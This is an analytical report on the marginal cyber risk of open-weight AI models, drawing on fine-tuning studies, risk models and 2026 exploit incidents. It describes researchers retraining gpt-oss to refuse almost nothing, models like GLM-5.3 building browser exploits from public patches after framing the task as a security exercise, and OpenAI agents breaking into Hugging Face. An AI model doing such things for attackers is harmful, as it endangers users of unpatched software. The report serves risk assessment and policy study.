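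Kapoor and colleagues noted in 2024 that looking for vulnerabilities isn't necessarily misuse, so the provider of a closed model has to guess what the user intends. Providers made both possible mistakes in 2026, when their safeguards let through the hacker Uren described and blocked Hugging Face's investigation.

Kapoor and colleagues expected others to repeat the analysis as models improved, so quoting their conclusion as a finding about 2026 models is a mistake. They also acknowledged that their method can't settle whether to release a model. It doesn't weigh the added harm against the benefits, and it can't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

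### Testing the most dangerous version a developer can make

The marginal risk framework does not specify how to measure what a determined attacker could do with an open model. Developers had usually reported how often a new model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, pointed out that this tests only the published version, which an attacker can retrain. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, they tried to make the most harmful version of it that an attacker could. They then compared that version with models people could already use.

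The researchers imagined a skilled team with strong training software and at least a million dollars for computing time. The team couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train gpt-oss further. In one experiment, the researchers rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none, and it kept its general abilities. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, giving it security tools and a web browser but blocking the sites that contained solutions. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

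The extra training raised the model's score on those challenges by no more than chance could explain. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model. On five small cyber ranges, no model, including o3, succeeded without hints. None of the other techniques the researchers tried, such as having the model choose the best of several possible next moves, added more than four percentage points.

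The researchers explained why the gains were small. The published gpt-oss never refused the hacking tasks, so training it to comply made no difference. The retrained model ignored its browser 74% of the time, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most of its failures had little to do with hacking, such as wasting time on slow commands, abandoning promising approaches too soon and guessing at answers.

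A developer can't assume from this that further training will never add much, as Z.ai's progress from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 showed. Wallace and colleagues used a fairly small training set with no real zero-days, and warned that they might have underestimated what an attacker could achieve.

OpenAI's choice of comparison also limits what the cyber test can show. For biology, its researchers compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models from other companies. For hacking, they compared it only with o3, because even the strongest released models were well below the level that OpenAI calls "High", at which a model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group agreed that the retrained model did not reach High for hacking. The card discusses whether gpt-oss would advance the abilities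 of open models, but only for biology. OpenAI therefore had reasonable evidence that gpt-oss was weak at hacking, but it had not measured what gpt-oss added to the open models attackers already had.

The result is now out of date, because Kimi K3, released less than a year later, could sometimes finish a whole cyber range. The method has held up better because it accounts for an attacker's ability to change the model. But it requires a developer to spend heavily looking for reasons not to release its own product, and outsiders can't easily check how hard the developer tried.

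Wallace and colleagues also calculated that gpt-oss would need about 367 tries at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. A well-funded group searching open-source code on its own machines might manage that many, but hundreds of failed attempts on a company's live network would probably attract attention. The threat implied by a test score therefore depends on the kind of attack.

### SaferAI's model of annual damage

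SaferAI, the non-profit that tested GLM-5.2's refusals, has tried to turn scores into sums of money. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, wrote nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. For each one they estimated four numbers and multiplied them:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

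One way to estimate an attack's chance of success is to break it into the tactics the attacker needs, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 tactics such as getting into a network and moving through it. The attack succeeds only if every necessary tactic does, so the estimate multiplies the chances of each tactic succeeding, given that the previous one worked.

In an invented example, an attack with five steps that each work 80% of the time succeeds about 33% of the time. Making one step certain raises this to 41%, but raising all five steps to 90% gives 59%. This is why Saxe worried about an AI agent that helps a little with many tasks, and why sceptics are less impressed by a model that is excellent at one task.

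The SaferAI team took its starting figures from past attacks and had an expert review them. No data could show how each figure would change as AI improved, so the team asked experts, using two benchmarks as a scale. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report them. Experts imagined an AI system that could complete a particular task and every easier one, then estimated figures such as the number of attackers and the chance of getting into the network.

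#### The panel of nine

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts considered one scenario, in which a moderately capable criminal group breaks into a small company through a public-facing application, steals its data, locks its files and demands a ransom. Each expert made 50 estimates, giving for each a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the true value lay within that range. The experts then discussed their reasoning online, with experienced forecasters leading the discussion, and made all their estimates again.

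The experts disagreed most about quantities (the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage). They agreed much more closely on probabilities, such as the chance that a given tactic would work. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the imagined AI became more capable, but disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, whereas one expert can expect ten times as many criminals as another.

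Better hacking tests are unlikely to settle the dispute. They bear most directly on the chance of success, where the experts were already fairly close. They provide much less information about whether new people will take up crime or whether existing gangs can handle more victims, which is what people like Saxe and Kaiser disagree about.

Murray and colleagues also could not easily tell which experts to trust. They checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when their answers were further from the group average, as people do if they know they might be wrong. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another, with an average of 0.38. One expert gave a figure one-third of the no-AI starting point, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

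To combine the answers, a computer repeatedly picked one expert at random, drew a value from that expert's range for each number, and multiplied the values. The average total was higher than three-quarters of the simulated totals. A few very high estimates can pull an average up this far, so the average alone is a poor guide to what most of the panel expected.

For the other eight scenarios, the team had a language model play five different cybersecurity experts, and a human expert looked for implausible answers. On the scenario the real panel had considered, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the panel's on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Under these settings, AI raised expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues don't recommend using the exact numbers for decisions.

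In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the accompanying paper on their general method, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) give a good reason for producing numbers anyway. They point out that a forecast of "significant" harm is almost impossible to refute. But if a risk model predicts ten times the damage and recorded losses hardly move, researchers can go back and find out which estimate was wrong.

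The risk model has two gaps that matter for open release. It leaves out new defences that people adopt in response, so it probably overstates the damage where they respond well. It also compares a world where criminals have AI with one where they don't, and assumes that they can use all of its abilities, either by getting around a closed model's safeguards or by altering an open one. Its results therefore measure the threat from AI in general. Open and closed release differ most in an attacker's chance of getting unrestricted access. Murray and colleagues say they could add a factor for this, but they left it out because even leading closed models were still easy to trick.

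### A worked example with invented figures

Invented figures show how much the answer depends on the comparison. All attacks here are of one type, and each success costs the victim $1 million:

| Situation | Attackers | Attempts each per year | Chance of success | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI tools | 100 | 10 | 5% | $50m |
| Older tools, including earlier open models | 140 | 10 | 7% | $98m |
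| New open model as well | 150 | 10 | 8% | $120m |

Comparing the new model with a world without AI gives $70 million of added harm a year. That is a correct estimate of the effect of AI tools as a whole, but older tools already caused $48 million of it, so this release adds $22 million.

Because the factors multiply, the added harm can't always be divided neatly between them. Starting from $50 million in damage, 50 more attackers alone would add $25 million, and a better chance of success alone would add $30 million. Both changes together would add $70 million. The extra $15 million arises because the new attackers also have the better chance of success.

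The estimate of added harm is also much less certain than the estimates of total damage. If an expert expects the new model to attract many beginners and estimates 300 attackers instead of 150, total damage doubles to $240 million, but the added harm rises more than sixfold, to $142 million. If another expert expects no newcomers beyond the 140, the added harm falls to $14 million. A 10% error in the $120 million total would be $12 million, more than half the estimated added harm. The SaferAI panel disagreed most about this kind of number.

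### The baseline problem

If developers publish five such models one after another, and each adds $22 million to expected damage, the total rises from $98 million to $208 million, more than four times what it was without AI. As a share of the damage expected before each release, the increase falls from 22% for the first model to 12% for the fifth. Each developer can honestly say that its model changed little, even though the five models together more than doubled expected damage.

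Wallace and colleagues wrote in 2025 that developers should consider total risk as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could gradually take open models to a dangerous level without any obvious jump. They argued this even though their own results suggested that gpt-oss added little risk.

A fixed baseline avoids the problem but creates another. If every developer must compare its model with a world without AI, the fifth developer gets the blame for all $158 million, although withholding its model would prevent only $22 million. The appropriate baseline depends on the decision. A developer choosing whether to publish one model needs the $22 million figure, while a government choosing whether to let the whole series continue needs the $110 million that the five releases add in total.

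The estimate also depends on timing. If another company would have published an equally capable open model four months later anyway, this release adds only four months of the extra $22 million a year in harm, or about $7 million. The claim that holding a model back is pointless rests on this calculation. But each company can make the same calculation about the other, and if both rely on it, neither will hold its model back.

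Comparing open release with closed models requires the access factor that Murray and colleagues left out. Suppose a closed model with the same abilities is already on sale, and its safeguards prevent half of the extra harm. The closed model then adds $11 million, and open release adds the other $11 million. Open release would add nothing if the safeguards never worked and the full $22 million if they always worked. Evidence that criminals can trick closed models therefore lowers the estimate of harm added by open release but raises the estimate of harm from AI overall.

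### What the 2026 proposals add

Several authors tried in 2026 to make these comparisons more systematic. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes basing how openly a model is released on its demonstrated safety and the risks of its context, rather than on a general preference for open or closed models. That still requires measuring the risk, which other proposals address.

#### Describing the attacker

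Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, argues that testers often leave unclear whom they are worried about. He wants them to describe the attacker before they run a test, much as medical researchers publish their plan of analysis before a trial. His profile has six parts:

- technical skill
- existing knowledge of the field
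- organisation
- equipment and other infrastructure
- money
- time available

An attacker profile would make results easier to compare. Wallace and colleagues described an attacker with plenty of money and expertise, but didn't specify how long the attacker would work. Neither their test nor Anthropic's Chrome experiment with GLM-5.3 can show what a beginner could do in a month. In the worked example, a profile would help explain why the number of attackers rises from 140 to 150.

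An attacker profile describes a type of attacker but doesn't show how many such people exist or want to commit crimes. Zhang notes that comparisons of marginal risk need shared baselines, which are difficult to establish. If one developer measures its model against web search and another uses the best existing open model as its baseline, their figures aren't comparable, even if they assume the same attacker.

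David Krueger, a machine learning professor, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Worst-case testing has the same limitation, because a better-equipped or more imaginative attacker may succeed where the developer's best attempt at misuse failed.

#### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai

Z.ai has also published rules for open releases, written with the safety consultancy Concordia AI. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) combine worst-case testing with marginal risk assessment for the most capable open models. They think developers need to find out, before release, what a model can do after hostile retraining, and should compare it with existing tools and closed models. They say most current evaluations do not make this comparison systematically.

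They sort potential attackers into four groups:

| Group | What its members can do |
|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run the model and use published tricks to get round its safeguards |
| Skilled developers | Adapt the model on a single machine with public tools |
| Professional teams | Retrain it fully and build software around it |
| Well-resourced actors | Match the developer's own expertise, data and computing power |

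A professional team can publish a copy of an open model without safeguards for ordinary users to download. In SaferAI's terms, one skilled team can raise the number of attackers. Tse and colleagues conclude that a developer should judge an open model by what the strongest group could turn it into, and that the level of ability that counts as dangerous should be lower for open models than for closed ones.

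The authors propose that developers test again whenever they change something important, including a model's post-training. Under this rule, GLM-5.3 would have needed new tests even though it shares a base model with GLM-5.2. Depending on the results, a developer would publish the weights, release the model in stages or to selected users, or suspend the release. The authors present GLM-5.3's two-week delay as an example of staged release.

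Tse and colleagues also accept that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, and they ask developers to review the trend periodically. But they base the intensity of testing on how close an open model is to the best closed ones, and allow simpler checks for models well below that level. If closed models keep improving, an open model that would have needed the most thorough tests one year might qualify for lighter ones the next, even though it could do just as much damage. Their fixed limits on dangerous abilities could prevent this, but only if developers apply them regardless of how the model compares with closed ones.

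The framework defines risk in terms of the setting in which people use a model, the attackers, the model's abilities and society's capacity to cope. It proposes a "holistic judgment" across all of these instead of a formula. That fits the limited state of knowledge, but two careful developers could examine the same model and reach opposite decisions. The framework doesn't estimate how much harm society can absorb or how many people belong to each group, and it doesn't set a level of cumulative harm at which releases should stop.

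Developers can't easily fill these gaps after release either. Casper and colleagues explain that the scattered use of open models makes it hard to study their effects or weigh their harms against their benefits. Tse and colleagues suggest using indirect evidence, such as altered models on public sites and patterns of abuse on comparable closed services. Abuse on closed services can show what criminals want from AI, but not how many of them have moved to a downloaded model.

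## Whether working exploits have led to damage

Researchers can also look at what attackers have done with the models they already have. A good place to start is the patch gap, the time between a fix's publication and its installation. An attacker can use the published fix to find the vulnerability, then needs only to build an exploit and reach some victims who haven't updated. If open models were making attacks much easier, these attacks should be among the first to cause more damage.

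### Six Firefox releases

Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's code before it ships the version that contains them, and it describes security fixes there as ordinary improvements. In October 2026 Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could pick out those fixes and attack the flaws behind them before users received the update. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that it succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Loading a web page was enough for the page to read a file from the visitor's computer and send it to the attacker. An attacker could use the same method to steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in to websites.

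According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), the researchers gave the model the Firefox version, a few simple tools and everything that was public on the release date. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users, and it then worked without further help. It had to work out which changes concerned security and which flaws to combine. In one attempt it gained control over part of the browser's memory, found that Firefox's other protections still blocked the attack, and added further stages until it worked.

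On the most recent Firefox versions, every attack also relied on a separate zero-day, a flaw that nobody had published. Epoch reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. The fix should make similar attacks harder, but it is unclear whether GLM-5.3 could find another such flaw.

Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the quickest took 12 hours. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, because the researchers also had to build a realistic offline test environment and run preliminary trials. They wanted to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, but a real beginner would have to do some of that preparation too. However, a criminal group might pay most of that larger sum only once and then attack each new release for about $1,000.

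Epoch spent about another $100,000 on similar attacks on Chrome, and all of them failed. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a newer open model might succeed. Anthropic's researcher had used a smaller GLM-5.3 to produce a Chrome exploit for about $20, but that model started with public information about known flaws. Epoch needed a way into the current release, which is much closer to what a criminal targeting ordinary users would need.

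No provider's safeguards stopped the work, not even those on Z.ai's own service. The researchers had described the task as a security exercise, but otherwise did what a real attacker would do. In this case, an attacker would therefore have gained little except privacy by downloading the weights.

### Anthropic's test on Firefox and Windows

In June, Anthropic had run a similar test on its own closed models with their safeguards switched off. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, gave each model a series of real patches and asked it to attack the unpatched software. Claude Mythos Preview did best:

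| | Firefox | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Patches tested | 18, all in the part that runs websites' JavaScript | 21, all in the kernel, the core of the system |
| What the model received | The changed source code | Compiled files from before and after the patch, with Microsoft's short public notice |
| Flaws it could trigger | 14 | 18 |
| Working exploits | 8 | 8 |
| Working exploits by the next best model, Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 0 |
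| Time or cost of the eight exploits | About 12 hours | $15,700, or about $2,000 each |

In the Windows test, a working exploit gave an ordinary user's account complete control of the machine. In the Firefox test, an exploit only had to break out of the JavaScript engine running on its own, without the rest of the browser's defences. Epoch's model had to defeat the whole browser but could choose its flaws from everything Mozilla had published, while Anthropic's model had to attack each patch it was given. The success rates of six out of six and eight out of 18 therefore don't show that GLM-5.3 is the better model.

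Attackers used to take much longer to exploit a patched flaw. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft patched the flaw it spread through. The security company Mandiant studied 25 N-days in 2020 and found that 16 had taken a month or more to exploit. Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour, while the fixes in the study took a median of 19 days to reach users. Microsoft's automatic update service takes about seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's machines and forces them to restart on day 11.

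Some attackers were exploiting flaws quickly before any of these models existed. Of the flaws known to be exploited in 2025, attackers hit about 29% on or before the day the flaws were published, according to a VulnCheck count cited by GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning. The count includes zero-days but leaves out the far more numerous flaws that no attacker bothered with. Better models may make the biggest difference to those neglected flaws. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as unlikely, or less likely, to be exploited. Mythos Preview could trigger 13 of those 14, and it built a complete exploit for one that Microsoft had put in its lowest category.

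Xiao and colleagues accept that an exploit is only one step in an attack, but argue that scarce expertise limited this step the most, so removing that limit should matter more than speeding up the other steps. If Kaiser, the former FBI official, is right that most attackers do well without new exploits, the effect should be smaller.

### The disclosures of October 2026

A real test of these arguments came in the second half of October, when several serious flaws became public within about a week. Practitioners called it "Black October", a name that Sundararajan, in *Black October*, applies to a wider group of incidents, including a compromised version of LiteLLM, a popular program for connecting software to AI models. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on* followed five of the incidents into November. The table gives its findings, with GitLab's two flaws on separate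 rows:

| Affected software | Fix or block | Attacks known by early November |
|---|---|---|
| PHP, which runs about 70% of websites (the flaws called PHP2Shell) | 21 October | Widespread attempts; confirmed break-ins through firewalls |
| Brotli, a tool for compressing web data | 21 October | Listed as exploited by the US government; few public details |
| Plex, a program people use to stream films from home | Early August | Confirmed; attackers installed software that mines cryptocurrency or relays traffic |
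| GitLab, a service for storing and building code (flaw with the maximum severity score) | 21 October | None reported |
| GitLab (an earlier flaw) | 12 October | Attempts, including one on the Alpine Linux project |
| Website certificates from the Indian company eMudhra | 17 October | None confirmed |

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists a vulnerability when it has evidence that attackers are using it, even if their attempts fail, so a listing alone does not show that an exploit caused damage. The security firm ELLIO recorded one attack on the Brotli flaw and replayed it 50 times in its laboratory, and the last stage failed every time.

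The most severe GitLab flaw attracted a great deal of attention, but there were no known attacks using it by early November. In mid-November, CNews' *Positive Technologies представила ноябрьский дайджест трендовых уязвимостей* (2026), a report on a Russian security company's monthly digest, still described only the two PHP flaws as actively exploited. It also said that the GitLab flaw had gone unnoticed for 12 years and that more than 10,000 potentially vulnerable GitLab servers were reachable from the internet.

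An attack can force its target to do recovery work even when nobody can prove that it succeeded. After an attack that targeted the earlier GitLab flaw, Alpine Linux found no sign that the attacker had got in but couldn't rule it out, so it rebuilt its server, reset every password and replaced its secret keys. Its staff had mistakenly installed the wrong update before the attack. The update they installed afterwards didn't fix the flaw either, because their server used a different version of a component from the one GitLab had repaired.

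#### Who found the PHP flaws

AI contributed to this part of the wave, but the models were closed and defenders were using them. The security company Calif used OpenAI's models to find the flaws and had built exploits by early August, with human experts doing part of the work. Google's security company Wiz found the flaws separately with in-house models. People had suspected some of the underlying problems for years. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reports that PHP's maintainers had known of the issue since 2024 but had not considered it urgent. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, and 73% of PHP installations were running unsupported versions.

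Somebody leaked technical details before the fix was ready. Amazon's honeypots, decoy servers that record attacks, had already logged an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the official announcement. Amazon couldn't tell how the attacker had learned of the flaws so early.

The announcement itself led to outages. In the UK, 32 government services went offline, largely as a precaution while staff installed updates, according to a Guardian report cited in *PHP2Shell: AI made old PHP bugs exploitable*. TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026) reports that some government and education organisations elsewhere in Europe also shut their websites in advance. These outages were harms from AI-assisted discovery and a leak, though no attacker caused them.

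#### Millions of attempts and few break-ins

Cloudflare counted tens of thousands of attempts to exploit PHP2Shell in the first 45 minutes after disclosure, and later millions. Almost none seem to have worked. Wiz said it had seen no complete exploit succeed in its own data. The flaws corrupt a server's memory, whose layout depends on the version of PHP and the software around it, so an exploit written for one server rarely works on another.

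That gave defenders some time. Wiz found that the number of exposed machines with the flaws fell by about 67% in the first week, but nearly half of the organisations affected at the start still had at least one vulnerable machine a week after disclosure. PHP is also built into products whose owners may not know it is there. By 28 October the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre was tracking 757 products, of which 218 were definitely vulnerable and 354 were still under investigation.

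In Hacktron's *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?*, a tester offers two possible explanations for the lack of mass attacks. Criminals may find stolen source code and customer records too hard to sell to be worth the risk of prison, or they may mostly use open models, which can't yet adapt the exploit. The tester's experiment supports the second explanation, since GLM-5.3 got the exploit working only on a local copy. But the first would still apply if open models improved, and the experiment can't show how much each contributes.

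### The firewall break-ins

The first confirmed damage came from a more skilled group. Palo Alto Networks firewalls have a management page that runs on PHP, and some customers had left that page open to the internet. According to Cybernews' *China-linked hackers exploit PHP2Shell to breach US government network*, the security company Dream found that attackers had identified about 19,000 such firewalls, narrowed them to 240 vulnerable ones in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, and taken control of 24.

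The attackers combined the PHP flaws with Fragnesia, a Linux vulnerability that had been public since May. They moved from one of the firewalls into the network of an unnamed organisation linked to the US government, took over its internal firewall management server and stole login details. Dream couldn't establish whether the attackers' attempts to create hidden accounts had worked. Palo Alto Networks' researchers checked the findings and estimated that the campaign had affected about 0.02% of the company's customer devices.

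Dream suspects a group working for the Chinese state, mainly because of the choice of targets, but has not named one. The attackers had studied the firewall's software and prepared their attack for nine versions of it, unlike a criminal who tries a published exploit on every server they can find. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Actor Compromises US Government Network Via Chained PHP2Shell* dates the attacks to 23 and 24 October, two or three days after the fix came out.

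Other attackers seem to have followed. Help Net Security's *Chinese hackers used VMware ESX zero-day* (2026) reports that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont said he knew of a ransomware group using PHP2Shell to enter organisations through Palo Alto firewalls. CNews reports that in November the security company Check Point described attacks on organisations in several countries. Palo Alto published fixes for Fragnesia on 25 November. Infosecurity Magazine's *Palo Alto Fixes Fragnesia Kernel Bug Chained With PHP2Shell in Firewall Attacks* notes that customers who had already installed the PHP fix were safe from this route.

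It is unclear whether an open model helped the attackers. Dream recovered their logs and tools and found Claude Code, Anthropic's program for letting an AI agent work on a computer, along with hacking tools set up to use DeepSeek models and Moonshot's Kimi models. It found no direct evidence that AI had written the exploit. The tools' settings don't prove that the attackers ran downloaded copies, because DeepSeek and Moonshot sell access to their models as well as publishing the weights. If Dream is right about the Chinese state's involvement, publishing the weights may have made little difference, since a state agency could probably have used a Chinese model anyway.

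### Attacks in which investigators found AI

As recently as July 2025, the security company Forescout found no clear evidence of real attackers reliably using AI to discover and exploit new flaws. It tested 50 models on finding and exploiting flaws, and all 16 of the open ones did badly on every task. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMs Fall Short in Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation* reports that experienced criminals on underground forums were sceptical about AI, and that most of the enthusiasm came from beginners.

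In 2026 the record is much fuller, but it is uneven on the question of open release:

| Case | Models or tools involved | What the evidence establishes |
|---|---|---|
| One intruder, at least 14 companies (published in June) | Closed: Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | The models did much of the technical work |
| Hugging Face (July) | Closed: OpenAI models under test | OpenAI's agents broke in; no criminal was involved |
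| Government and education targets in Asia (published in September) | Closed: Claude. From developers that publish weights: Qwen and DeepSeek | The operator used AI agents in the attacks |
| Palo Alto firewalls (October) | Claude Code; tools set up for DeepSeek and Kimi | AI tools were present; their part in the exploit is unknown |
| Attacks with ARTEX (FBI alert in November) | Not identified | Attackers used a tool that needs a language model |

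OALABS Research pieced together the first case from the hacker's files, and Uren described it. The case is the clearest evidence that a model can give a criminal skills they lack. It also suggests what a beginner could do with an open model of similar ability, but nobody has yet published comparable files from an attacker who used one.

The Asian campaign comes closer. Hunt.io, a company that tracks attackers' servers, published *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026) after giving the affected countries' response teams time to act. The report describes the campaign as the second of its kind the company had found, separate from one in July in which an operator used Claude Code and DeepSeek together in four countries. The targets included an archive of Taiwan's Kuomintang party and an Indonesian ministry. Hunt.io calls the tools "commercial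 AI models", which suggests the operator used hosted services. If so, open release mattered only indirectly, by helping Chinese models become cheap and popular.

Investigators in these cases linked attackers to models from open-weight developers, so the cases don't rule out a role for open models in crime. But so far, the attacks in which a model's contribution is clearest involved closed models.

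### Power, water and hospitals

Most of the worst forecasts concern essential services, where there is the least evidence of AI-related damage. The October disclosures disrupted government websites, and the firewall campaign reached a network linked to the US government. The FBI's alert on ARTEX listed healthcare organisations among the targets. None of this is evidence that an AI-assisted attack has disabled a hospital's equipment or cut off a town's water.

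The closest recent case is an Iran-aligned group's claims to have attacked US industrial sites in September. DomainTools' *MrHex* judges from video that the group probably did gain access to the control screen of at least one petroleum facility, but its claims of explosions and contamination remain unverified. DomainTools treats the case as a "hack-and-leak" campaign, in which attackers publicise what they have taken to embarrass or frighten their opponents, not as AI-assisted hacking. Attackers can still get into industrial systems by older methods, and they have reasons to exaggerate what they did there.

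A long patch gap is still most dangerous in essential services. Xiao and colleagues note that industrial control systems and medical devices often allow updates only at fixed times, depend on the manufacturer for new software or have to stay running. A pump controller may go without a fix for much longer than the days a browser user waits. Attackers' lack of time and expertise has given these systems some protection, which shrinks if a model can build an exploit from a patch for a few thousand dollars. But an exploit for a browser or Windows doesn't work on a pump controller, and neither Epoch nor Anthropic tested a pump controller in these studies.

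Operators may also be slow to report incidents, or may never learn their cause. A water company that finds its control computer locked has to restore service, and working out which AI model the attackers used, if any, will probably come last.

### Why investigators can rarely name the model

No provider logs what a downloaded model does, so the only record is on the attacker's own machine. The victim's logs show the commands, but these look much the same whether a person, a closed model or an open model wrote them.

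Investigators therefore depend on attackers' mistakes. OALABS and Dream both worked from files the attackers had left on servers. Careless attackers are more likely to be found this way, so the documented cases may not be typical. An attacker who runs a model privately to avoid being traced probably also deletes files.

Even a recovered machine may not show which AI model an attacker used. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, examined one attacker who had installed four AI coding tools, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code. The attacker had limited the local storage of responses for one of the tools, so Unit 42 could not verify whether the attacker had used it. The attacker ran only two sessions with Qwen Code, but had set it up to work with several different models, among them GLM and Kimi. Because a tool can be set up this way, finding a company's program on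 a machine doesn't establish whose model did the work. The attacker also sent the traffic for Claude Code and Codex through a third-party relay to make it harder to trace.

To show that an open release caused an attack, an investigator would have to establish more than the name of the model:

- The attacker ran the weights privately, or used a copy without safeguards, and did not simply pay for the developer's own service.
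- The model did something that mattered to the outcome.
- The attacker could not have managed the same thing with a closed model, an older open one or ordinary tools.

None of the cases in the table meets all of these conditions, and the last condition is hard to prove for any single attack. The case of the intruder with 14 victims would not meet it even if he had used Qwen, because closed models had worked well for him.

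### What a lack of confirmed cases can show

As a hypothetical example, suppose investigators identify a privately run open model in 5% of the attacks that depended on one. The chance of seeing no confirmed case would be about 36% (0.95²⁰) if there had been 20 such attacks and about 5% if there had been 60. The absence of confirmed cases would then be strong evidence against hundreds of attacks but almost none against 20. If investigators could identify the model in only 1% of attacks, the chance of seeing no confirmed case would be more than half even with 60 attacks.

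A rise in reported flaws is poor evidence of damage. Lambert, now less sure that an open Mythos would have been fine, points to a steep rise in published vulnerabilities. But defenders using Mythos Preview found more than 10,000, according to Fasano and colleagues, and defenders also found the PHP flaws. More disclosures may mainly mean that more people are looking. They also lead to more patches for attackers to study, so defenders' discoveries can raise the danger for anyone who updates late.

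At the end of October the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals, and the press reported that hackers were suspected of stealing billions. Lambert mentioned the incident but thought cryptocurrency was a poor guide to whether new vulnerabilities were causing harm, because hackers have been stealing from the industry for many years.

Evidence of damage also arrives late. CrowdStrike reported in October that Chinese spies had been exploiting a flaw in VMware's software to reduce what their victims' systems recorded. The most recent intrusion it described happened in early 2026, before the flaw was publicly disclosed in July. GLM-5.3's weights came out at the end of August. If a group used them in an attack in September and its victims took as long to find out, the first public account might not appear until the spring of 2027.
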